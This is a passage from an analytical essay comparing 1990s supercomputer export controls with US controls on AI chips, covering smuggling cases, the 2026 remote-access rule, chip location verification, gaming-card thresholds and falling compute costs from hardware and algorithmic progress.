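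Other American cases are much smaller. A plea deal in the case of the company Hao Global covered 1,776 H100s. Epoch AI also lists about 1,600 H100s in a case against ALX Solutions and 400 A100s in one involving Janford Realtor. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* mentions another case, in which prosecutors allege that a Thai company helped route Nvidia chips to Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies. In Singapore, authorities have charged three people with fraud over servers worth $390 million.

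The largest allegation outside the courts concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws. Epoch AI doesn't assume that the other roughly 50,000 went to China, and its lowest estimate of how many did is zero.

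### Whether a whole cluster is easier to control

A single server can become untraceable after it is sold, but a company that wants to compete at the frontier needs thousands of servers at one or a few sites. By Epoch AI's median estimate, a cluster equal to the largest of 2025 would require almost half of all the AI chips smuggled into China through the end of that year.

Large orders attract attention. When one Chinese broker arranged a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, Nvidia required an on-site inspection because of its size. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the known smuggling allegations, or 89 percent. If smuggling is this concentrated, vendors and officials could stop most of it by closely watching a few hundred of the largest buyers. The two companies' true share is probably lower, since journalists and prosecutors are more likely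 to find a large operation than a small one.

Big orders are much more common than they were in 1995. Only a few institutions could afford a Cray then, while cloud companies in many countries now have legitimate reasons to buy tens of thousands of accelerators. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the intermediary, but according to the indictment, many servers had already gone through.

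A cluster's size does little to help American officials once the chips are in China. They may be able to see a large data center in satellite images, but they can't close it, and selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal under Chinese law. A buyer can also divide a training run among several sites, as Google did with a 12-billion-parameter model.

The supercomputers of the early 1980s were also poor targets for smuggling because they needed prolonged support from the vendor. Johnston lists this, along with their large size and small numbers, among the reasons controls worked until the mid- to late 1980s. The owner of a modern cluster also needs replacement parts and software updates, but the United States has made limited use of this dependence. When BIS tightened its guidance on Chinese companies' foreign data centers in May 2026, it didn't cut off servicing for the servers already there.

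The cluster argument therefore holds for chip purchases and for data centers outside China. If somebody is checking, officials have a better chance of catching a large diversion early than they had with workstations. The argument applies much less to smaller jobs, such as running a finished model, for which a few scattered servers may be enough.

### Inspections then and now

In the 1990s the American government sometimes learned of a diversion only because the buyer talked about it. In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister announced that his ministry had bought several Silicon Graphics computers for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The computers were rated at about 4,500 MTOPS, more than twice the limit for Russian military buyers, and Silicon Graphics had no license to export them. The company said Russian officials had described the work as environmental science, although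 the laboratory's website mentioned the design of nuclear explosives.

Sixteen IBM computers also reached Arzamas-16, another Russian weapons laboratory, and a Sun computer turned up at a military institute in Changsha, China. The rules at the time largely left exporters to judge whether a buyer was civilian. In November 1997 Congress required exporters to notify the government before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to China, Russia and certain other countries, and gave officials ten days to object. The law also required officials to check on each of these machines after delivery.

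China refused to let American officials visit the high-performance computers it had imported from the United States until June 1998. *High Performance Computers*, a chapter of the Cox Committee's 1999 report, reports that China may have received 603 of these machines since 1996, and that American officials had carried out only one check there. Under the June 1998 agreement, they could request visits to some machines, with substantial limits. By 2002 the Commerce Department had a backlog of about 700 checks.

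Even a successful visit could confirm only where a computer was, not what its owner did with it. This was a serious problem in the 1990s, when civilian buyers faced looser limits than military ones. The 2022 controls cover both kinds of buyer, so for most advanced chips it is enough to know whether they are in China, which is easier to check than how they are used. Licensed sales of the H20 and H200 bring back the problem of verifying use for those chips.

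The government spends little on enforcement. CNAS put BIS's annual enforcement budget at $55 million and estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million from three reported cases. The servers in the Supermicro case were worth 45 times the enforcement budget. The White House asked Congress to raise BIS's total budget from $191 million to $313 million for 2026. CNAS supported the increase and argued that more fines would probably pay for it. It also proposed that sellers notify BIS whenever a controlled chip changes hands abroad, and that the government reward whistleblowers.

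In 1998, Senator Cochran objected that a government can make any computer uncontrollable by refusing to pay for control, and his objection applies more strongly to AI chips. A large part of the known smuggling went through a few companies while enforcement spending was falling in real terms, so it is hard to tell how much of the leakage a better-funded agency could have stopped. Enforcement also depends on whether the government is willing to act. According to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that four government agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but that the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not.

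### Renting chips in other countries

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often use restricted chips without smuggling them. It could, for example, send its data and programs over the internet to a data center in Malaysia, train a model there and download it. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how companies such as Megaspeed built data centers across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, then sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies.

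American law had long allowed foreign companies to rent computing power remotely. BIS said in a 2009 opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The controls covered the movement of chips, which remote rental doesn't require. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called remote access a "path of least resistance" for companies that couldn't import chips.

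Chinese companies also acquired chips through their own subsidiaries abroad. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have required licenses to export advanced chips almost anywhere. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which left exporters unsure whether sales to these subsidiaries needed a license. Tom's Hardware reports a claim that the subsidiaries obtained hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that such sales did need a license, but let legitimate data centers keep using the chips they already had.

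The rule of November 19, 2026 goes further. BIS released it, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. Its stated purpose, according to BIS, is to bring the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out who needs a license:

- Anyone in the world who exports, re-exports or transfers controlled AI chips needs one if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is in one of these places.
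- Data centers that already provide this much computing power to such companies must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or face restrictions on future exports to them.
- Shipments of controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a license whoever the final customer is, unless the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary.

"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million across the chips concerned. The H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to:

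$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ H100s}$$

That limit is low by AI companies' standards. Running at peak speed for 90 days, 760 H100s could perform about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> 16-bit operations, less than a third of what it took to train GPT-4. The rule counts linked data centers together, and it also applies if an operator buys chips for another purpose and later uses them to serve Chinese customers. It exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, which the Commerce Department considers less of a threat.

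The big advantage of controlling rented chips over smuggled ones is that the operator can cut off a customer at any time. For this reason, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim of CNAS have argued that the United States should rent AI chips to China rather than sell them. The disadvantage is that officials again have to know who is using a machine, and they depend on data center operators to identify customers correctly. Exporters had a similar responsibility in the 1990s, and Silicon Graphics failed to recognize that one of its customers was a nuclear weapons laboratory.

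The American government can threaten a stronger penalty now than it could in the 1990s. In January 1998 the Commerce Department drafted rules that would have made foreign buyers report how they used their computers. Industry officials dismissed the rules as unenforceable, and the draft apparently had no penalty for buyers who failed to report. A data center operator who ignores the 2026 rule risks losing access to new Nvidia chips, which have no good substitute. Nvidia has also reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

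The rule is too new for anyone to know how well it works, but by early December SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled since the rule came out. It also expects Chinese developers to move some of their training to China and run finished models abroad. That would increase their need for chips inside China and make smuggling more profitable.

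### Checking a chip's location

The safeguards of the 1990s relied on people. For the most powerful computers, the government could require the vendor's staff to monitor the machine on site and restrict who had passwords. A 1991 study by the American and Russian academies of sciences proposed that American officials also examine detailed logs of how Russian customers used their machines. These methods could reveal misuse and were practical for a few dozen supercomputers, but they needed staff for each installation, which would be prohibitively expensive for millions of chips.

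Location verification would automate part of the work. CNAS proposes software that lets a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China. In one version, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so the chip's greatest possible distance from the server is:

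$$d = \frac{c \times t}{2}$$

Here *c* is the speed of light, 300,000 kilometers per second, and *t* is the round-trip time. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, so it can't be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because network delay could have caused it, and the operator would have to test again from a closer server. The method also works only if the secret key stays inside the chip.

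This kind of check would have been especially useful in the Megaspeed case, where the dispute is about how many chips are still in the data centers. Nvidia or BIS could have sent a request to every chip and investigated any that did not respond. Regular checks would also show which sellers' chips tend to go missing. CNAS points out that BIS could require these checks as a condition of export licenses without a new law.

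As introduced in Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required location verification for advanced chips within six months of becoming law. It would also have required exporters to tell BIS when they learned that a chip had been diverted. Software could help sooner than the on-chip enforcement tools that Ansari considers years away. But software may be unable to check chips that left the factory without a suitable secret key, and chips already in China are out of reach.

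Location verification also can't show who is using a chip over a network. A chip in Malaysia would pass the test even if a Chinese company were renting it. To enforce the November 2026 rule, data center operators would still have to check who their customers are and record how much computing power each one uses, much as the 1991 study proposed for supercomputers in Russia.

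## Falling chip prices and the spread of powerful consumer chips

In August 1999 Apple launched a desktop computer that exceeded an American export limit. TechJunkie's *Was Apple’s 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* gives the 450 MHz version a rating of 2,775 MTOPS, while the limit for military buyers in countries such as China and Russia was 2,000. If the rating falls in proportion to clock speed, the slowest version, at 400 MHz, was also over the limit, at about 2,470 MTOPS. That version cost $1,599 in February 2000, according to Apple (2000).

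Steve Jobs, who ran Apple, turned this into publicity. Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* quotes Jobs as saying that Apple was "prohibited from exporting it to over 50 nations worldwide". A television advertisement showed the computer surrounded by tanks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4*, it ended with a joke about Intel's rival chips: "As for Pentium PCs, well, they're harmless."

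The actual rules were much milder. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) let civilian buyers in those 50 countries get computers of up to 12,300 MTOPS without a license. Sales above 2,000 MTOPS but within that limit needed only the ten-day notice that Congress had introduced in 1997. Military buyers needed a license above a lower limit, but on January 23, 2000 the government raised both that limit and the notice threshold to 6,500 MTOPS. Officials had concluded that machines below that level were too common to control. At a briefing in July 1999, the Bureau gave ordinary business servers from IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Compaq as examples.

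Even a ten-day notice becomes unworkable when the product is a popular desktop computer. GAO's Harold Johnson testified in October 1999 that exporters had proposed 938 sales in a little over 13 months, or about 70 a month (House Armed Services Committee, *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports*, 2000). Officials demanded license applications for 101 of them and approved only 16, so the notices helped them identify doubtful buyers. But officials had made only 104 of the required visits to the 390 machines exported in fiscal year 1998. A successful personal computer could have added thousands of sales a month.

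In February 2000 a group of computer companies pointed out that a single Itanium, the chip Intel was about to release, would be rated at 6,132 MTOPS. Chips like this would soon make the latest thresholds obsolete too, according to CCRE's *U.S. Computer Industry Endorses New Export*.

### Which products exceed 4,800

The AI chip rules also began with a threshold close to an existing product, Nvidia's A100, which was already two years old. Gupta and Reddie (2023), in *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls*, observe that the October 2022 limits matched it almost exactly. Five days after the rules came out, Nvidia began selling the RTX 4090, a gaming card with a slightly higher total processing performance (TPP) than the A100. The card cost $1,599, the same as Apple's cheapest G4, while Gupta and Reddie put the A100 at over $6,000 or over $15,000, depending on its memory.

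Working out a card's TPP from Nvidia's specifications takes one extra step. Nvidia often advertises the speed a chip reaches when half the numbers in certain patterns are zeros, because the chip can skip them. This doubles the figure, but the export rules count only the speed without skipping. Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090, its top gaming card of 2025, at 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore:

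$$\frac{3{,}352}{2} \times 4 = 6{,}704$$

The table gives the same calculation for several Nvidia products, using speeds without skipping.

| Product | Launched | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP | Multiple of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (data center) | 2020 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 1.04 |
| H100 (data center) | 2022 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 3.30 |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 2022 | 661 | 8 | 5,288 | 1.10 |
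| RTX 4090D (gaming, for China) | 2023 | 588 | 8 | 4,704 | 0.98 |
| RTX 5080 (gaming) | 2025 | 900 | 4 | 3,600 | 0.75 |
| RTX 5090 (gaming) | 2025 | 1,676 | 4 | 6,704 | 1.40 |
| DGX Spark (desktop AI computer) | 2025 | 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 0.42 |

The best gaming cards therefore already exceed the threshold. The RTX 5080, which launched at $999, would exceed it with one-third more performance, a gain its successor could easily deliver. Among desktop AI machines, Nvidia's DGX Spark is well below the threshold, but the larger DGX Station contains a data-center chip far above it.

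Even so, gaming cards are improving more slowly than computers did in the 1990s. Nvidia's top card in September 2020, the RTX 3090, has a TPP of about 2,270. Between that card and the RTX 5090 of January 2025, TPP doubled about every 33 months, while the computer threshold of the 1990s doubled every 15 to 16 months. Most of the gain came with the RTX 4090. The RTX 5090 has a TPP only 27 percent higher than the RTX 4090 and cost 25 percent more at launch, so it offered almost no extra TPP per dollar.

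Data-center chips have meanwhile improved faster than gaming cards. The RTX 3090 had 46 percent of the A100's TPP, the RTX 4090 had 33 percent of the H100's, and the RTX 5090 has 19 percent of the B200's. In the terms of the 1995 Stanford study, the gap in which a threshold can work has widened, at least for single chips. A threshold of 10,000 TPP would exempt all of these gaming cards and still cover the H100. But it would let Nvidia sell China data-center chips twice as fast as the A100, which is a good reason for separate rules for gaming and data-center chips.

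### How the rules treat gaming cards and ordinary processors

The 2023 rule makes that separation based on whether the manufacturer designed or marketed a chip for data centers. If it did neither and the chip's TPP is below 4,800, the AI chip rule doesn't apply, whatever the chip's performance density. The RTX 5080 is exempt on this basis, even though its 378-square-millimeter chip has a performance density of about 9.5, well above the limit of 5.92. Nvidia would need a license to sell China a data-center chip with the same specifications.

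For gaming cards at or above 4,800, the Bureau of Industry and Security created a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The seller needs a written purchase order and must notify the Bureau, which then has 25 days to review the sale. The exception doesn't cover military buyers. The process is very similar to the one that applied to the Power Mac G4, but the wait is longer.

The Bureau said it wanted to keep the rule from catching more and more consumer chips. But the exclusion has the same fixed limit of 4,800, so it only delays the problem. Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090D, a version of the RTX 4090 for China with some processing units disabled and a TPP 2 percent below the threshold. Buyers in China lose little, whether they want the card for gaming or for running AI models.

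General-purpose processors, or CPUs, have also begun to reach the limits. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined more than 900 AI chip products and found that thirteen of Intel's Xeon server processors appeared to need a notification before export to China. Three Prodigy processors from Tachyum, and Tesla's D1 chip, might need a full license. CSET thinks the Bureau probably never meant to control CPUs, or didn't expect them to get this fast so soon.

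The reason is that designers now put small units for multiplying tables of numbers inside each processor core. CPU makers rarely publish a speed for AI work, so CSET multiplies the number of cores by the operations each one performs per clock cycle and by the number of cycles per second. Take a processor with 64 cores that run at 2.9 billion cycles a second and perform 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle:

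$$64 \times 2{,}048 \times 2.9 \text{ billion} \approx 380 \text{ trillion per second} \qquad \text{TPP} = 380 \times 8 = 3{,}040$$

That is below 4,800 but above 2,400, where the rule's lower tier for data-center chips begins.

CPUs come closer than gaming cards to repeating the problems of the 1990s, because every data center needs them. They are also harder for chip factories to screen, because factories look for designs that combine high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with more than 50 billion transistors, and CPUs rarely use HBM. The immediate danger is limited, though. CSET knew of companies running finished models on CPUs, including Alibaba's cloud business and South Korea's Naver, but of none training models mainly on them. Manufacturers could also disable the multiplying units in chips for China. CSET expects more CPUs to cross the export limits as they improve.

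### How fast AI computing gets cheaper

Epoch AI estimates that the TPP a dollar buys has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The data are consistent with doubling times from 1.4 to 2.3 years. Epoch AI (2026) still gave the 49 percent figure in November, although the underlying sales data end in 2025. The estimate covers 24 data-center chips and gives more weight to the ones customers spent more on.

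The 1990s threshold rose somewhat faster, but it followed the speed of whole computers regardless of price, while Epoch AI's figure measures performance per dollar. By Epoch AI's measure, a chip that is twice as fast and costs twice as much is no improvement. Nvidia's 2025 GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much after adjusting for inflation.

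A fixed training job shows what this could mean for export controls. Suppose a developer wants to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If it achieves 40 percent of that in practice, the job takes:

$$\frac{10^{25}}{0.4 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 3{,}600} \approx 7.0 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

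At $2 per chip-hour, this costs about $14 million. To finish in 90 days, the developer would need about 3,250 H100s.

If hardware keeps improving at Epoch AI's rate, and the savings reach customers in full, the cost in millions of dollars after *t* years is:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{14}{1.49^{\,t}}$$

The cost falls to $4.2 million after three years, $1.9 million after five and $260,000 after ten. Because the trend is uncertain, the five-year figure could be anywhere from $1.1 million to $3 million. Better algorithms would reduce the cost further. A university department in the 2030s could therefore afford a job that only a well-funded company can afford today, much as ordinary computers became capable of fighter design work in the 1990s.

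Buyers in China don't automatically share in these gains, however, because almost all of the improvement came from new generations of chips, which the controls keep out of the country. In Epoch AI's figures for the third quarter of 2025, the H20, Nvidia's chip for China, delivered about a third of the H100's TPP per dollar, while the GB300 delivered 2.3 times the H100's. An unrestricted customer therefore got about seven times as much TPP for the same money. This comparison understates the H20's value, since TPP ignores its fast memory, and Epoch AI warns that prices in restricted markets are especially uncertain. Still, there was no comparable gap in the 1990s, when faster desktop computers soon became available to nearly everyone.

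### Why prices rose in 2026

Renting an H100 became much more expensive in 2026, although the chip was four years old. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price under a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that by mid-October transactions averaged $2.74 an hour on one index and the typical advertised rate was $3.53. The table applies these prices to the same 7 million chip-hours.

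| Price | Dollars per chip-hour | Cost of 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | 1.70 | $11.9 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | 2.35 | $16.5 million |
| Transactions, October 2026 | 2.74 | $19.2 million |
| Advertised, October 2026 | 3.53 | $24.8 million |

Hardware improvement alone should have cut the cost by about a third in a year. Judging by the contract and transaction prices, the cost rose by about 60 percent. The two measures don't cover exactly the same kind of rental, but this can hardly explain such a large difference.

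Newer chips became more expensive to rent too. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* cites Silicon Data figures showing that the price of renting a B200 without a long contract rose 28 percent between May and November. Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that customers were renewing leases on H100-generation chips at up to twice the original price. The price of buying an H100 was about the same as in 2023. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), from a company that rents out chips, found H100s on sale for $25,000 to $35,000 in July, and Epoch AI's figure for 2023 is $30,000.

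SemiAnalysis attributes the increase mainly to demand, especially from AI agents, which use far more computing than a chatbot answering a question. Supply problems added to the increase. In early 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of memory were on track to reach four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, so some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new data centers.

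The technical trend may be continuing despite the shortage. A shortage can keep the rent on an old chip high while new chips keep delivering more computing per dollar, and Eastmoney reports that the price customers pay per unit of AI output was still falling. Prices for two-year B200 contracts rose by only 14 percent, half as much as short-term rental prices, which may mean that buyers expect the shortage to ease. The 49 percent trend is therefore a poor guide to what a developer will pay next year, but probably a better guide to costs over a decade.

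The shortage helps the export controls by making a large training run more expensive for a Chinese developer who rents chips abroad or buys them from smugglers. But it also works against the controls by making smuggling more tempting and Huawei's chips easier to sell.

### What gaming cards lack

About two and a half RTX 5090s have the same TPP as one H100 and cost much less. They are still poor value for training large models because of several factors that TPP doesn't measure.

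Memory size is the most obvious limit on training with consumer chips. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes and the H100 has 80. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to hold the parameter itself, its gradient and some records of earlier adjustments. At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 1,120 gigabytes, which takes at least 14 H100s or 35 RTX 5090s. Workshops in China have got around part of this limit by moving the RTX 4090's chip to a new circuit board with twice the memory.

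Once a developer has split a model among 35 cards, the cards have to exchange data constantly, which they do slowly. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with neighboring chips. The RTX 5090 lacks such a link and uses the ordinary connection inside a PC, which carries at most 128 gigabytes a second. Developers can work around this, as Pluralis did with its small model, but they lose a good deal of efficiency.

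Consumer chips also have less memory bandwidth than data center chips. The RTX 5090 reads its memory at 1,792 gigabytes a second, about half the H100's rate. Desktop AI machines have more memory than gaming cards but read it more slowly. The DGX Spark's 128 gigabytes can hold a 70-gigabyte model that won't fit on a single gaming card, but its bandwidth is only 273 gigabytes a second. It could generate at most four tokens a second with that model, compared with 48 for an H100.

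Nvidia's license terms also forbid customers from running its gaming-card software in data centers, except for work such as cryptocurrency mining. Large cloud companies have good reason to comply because they depend on Nvidia for other products, but the terms are unlikely to stop a Chinese buyer who is already evading export controls.

These limits matter much less for running a finished model. Three RTX 5090s, which together cost about $6,000 at launch prices, can hold that same 70-gigabyte model. A government would have to control gaming cards as strictly as data-center chips to stop people from running models of this size, and it would probably fail for the same reasons that made the Power Mac G4 uncontrollable.

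Epoch AI estimated that the largest known AI data center in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Matching its TPP would take about 3.5 million RTX 5090s, before allowing for their weaknesses.

How long gaming cards stay this far behind depends partly on what manufacturers choose to build. In the 1990s ordinary customers paid for the development of fast processors, which the makers of large parallel computers then used in their machines. Nvidia, by contrast, now earns most of its money from data centers, which brought in $107.6 billion, or 93 percent, of the $115.8 billion in quarterly revenue it reported in November 2026. While memory is scarce, Nvidia has little reason to put more of it into gaming cards and undercut its most profitable products. A competitor without a large data-center business would have less to lose by selling a cheap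 card with plenty of fast memory.

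## Getting the same AI capability from less computing

In 1995 the Stanford team could treat the computing power needed for a military job as almost fixed, because better software reduced it only slowly. For AI, the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls several-fold every year. If the 958 MTOPS needed to design the F-22 had fallen sixfold a year, engineers could have designed a comparable plane with 27 MTOPS two years later.

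In the 1990s, ordinary computers became increasingly able to do the jobs that officials wanted to protect. With AI, the computing needed for a given capability also falls over time, so a rival can reach that capability later without getting more chips.

### How researchers measure efficiency

If a developer needed 10<sup>25</sup> operations last year to reach a certain test score and needs 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> this year, algorithmic efficiency has risen fivefold. The term is slightly misleading, because better training data also reduce the computing needed. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho thinks that data may explain much of the real-world gain in efficiency.

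One way to estimate the gain is to pick a score, find the AI models that reached it with the least computing at different dates, and draw a line through them. The line is usually based on a handful of models, and some lines give absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold gain a year. The other way is to fit a statistical model of capability, computing and date to data on a large collection of AI models. Both methods are less reliable because companies often don't disclose how much computing they used.

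Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took the statistical approach with models from 2012 to 2023. They looked only at pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The computing needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. As a yearly gain, that is:

$$2^{12/8.4} \approx 2.7$$

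The interval runs from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year. Ho later conceded that the calculation assumed all labs had equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that the assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) produced a newer estimate from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. Most tests are useful for only a year or two before models do too well on them, so they put all the results on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the difference between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, and is 50 percent when the two are equal. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, has 2.65.

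They then related capability, *C*, to the number of training operations, *F*:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here *k* is how much capability improves with more computing, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. To find *k*, they compared small and large models within three families of Meta's Llama models, because each family used the same methods throughout. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer with the older methods could have got the same improvement only by multiplying its computing by:

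$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 5.9$$

The sixfold figure comes from this. The range is wide, from 1 (no gain) to 50, mainly because the Llama families give different values of *k*. One family implies a fourfold gain a year and another a twentyfold gain. Using the models with the best methods for their date, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate to ninefold.

Other estimates are broadly similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Ho's own best guess, which also counts the training that follows pre-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. No single figure here deserves much weight, but several different methods all give a large gain.

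A follower may care more about how little computing it needs to reach a score that somebody else has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast that amount fell from 2023 to 2025. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the dangers of advanced AI.) It uses only models that reached a given score with less computing than any earlier model. The median reduction across scores was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgment was 60-fold. The author expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200. A commenter on the paper's full version considered the rate too high, but thought the older estimate of threefold was too low for followers because it leaves out distillation and later training.

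### Gains that appear only in large training runs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the gains to particular inventions. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more computing it then needed. The improvements they tested reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of 10 in total. Including estimates from other research for inventions they couldn't test, the total reduction from 2012 to 2023 was less than 100-fold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated a 22,000-fold reduction over the same period.

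Their explanation is that the most important inventions save more computing as training runs get larger. The biggest was the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older network called the LSTM. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to a typical large run of 2023 gives a factor of 352, or 3,360 with the other inventions included. That is a 2.1-fold saving each year for developers with big budgets, compared with about 1.5-fold at most for those whose training runs stayed small.

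Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate how an algorithm's benefit can depend on scale. A new design might save only 10 percent in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations but make a run of 10<sup>25</sup> four times as efficient. Someone who tested it only in small runs might well discard it.

If this is right, counting chips understates the damage chip controls do. A developer with few chips gains less from each published invention and has more trouble finding new ones. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on computing, including regulation, could slow algorithmic progress. The computing savings on a fixed job should also shrink over time, because each improvement makes the run smaller, and improvements help less in smaller runs.

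The evidence is thin, though. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Ho also notes that models improved a lot in the preceding year without much growth in training computing, which is easier to explain by better data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another explanation, that developers may have invented methods that suit large runs because they expected more computing every year. In that case, Chinese developers who expect a shortage have good reason to look for methods that work in small runs, and might find some that richer companies have overlooked.

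### How much computing current models take

Until recently, outsiders had to guess how much computing went into the leading American models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of the company's internal figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a response to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for limits on AI development. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that were the most capable available.

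A 90-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 32,500 H100s working at 40 percent of their peak speed. That is a ninth the size of the largest data centers at the end of 2025, and 5 percent of the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by then. A single run of this size would not strain China's supply of smuggled chips, though assembling a cluster as large as the American ones would.

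*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the disclosed figure includes the training after pre-training, and backslashN sees the disclosure as bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring large clusters. But another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more, and guessed that they did. Nesov also thinks that matching the strongest Claude models would take at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, even with the better methods of 2026.

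Kaplan attributes the low figures to fast algorithmic progress. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he even thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a single run. State laws in California and New York use this number to decide which models count as frontier models, and Anthropic wants lawmakers to lower it to 10<sup>25</sup>. Because training capable models takes less and less computing, this threshold may have to fall, unlike the 1990s thresholds, which had to rise.

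The same figures show how much of the recent improvement happened after pre-training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text when pre-training ended, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. Estimates based on pre-training do not count such gains.

### The $14 million job two years later

Better algorithms and cheaper hardware multiply each other's effect. At $2 per chip-hour, a job of 10<sup>25</sup> operations costs about $14 million. Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year and the computing a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, the slower of the rates that Sastry and colleagues reported. After two years, reaching the same capability costs:

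$$\frac{\$14\text{ million}}{6^2 \times 2^{2/2.5}} \approx \frac{\$14\text{ million}}{63} \approx \$220{,}000$$

Algorithms contribute a factor of 36 to the 63, and hardware contributes the remaining factor of 1.7. The choice of hardware trend matters little, since Epoch AI's faster trend of 49 percent a year would put the cost at $175,000. But the estimate of algorithmic efficiency matters a great deal, so the table repeats the calculation with four different estimates. The last column leaves out hardware improvement, because the controls keep newer chips from Chinese buyers, and gives the number of H100s needed to finish the job in 90 days.

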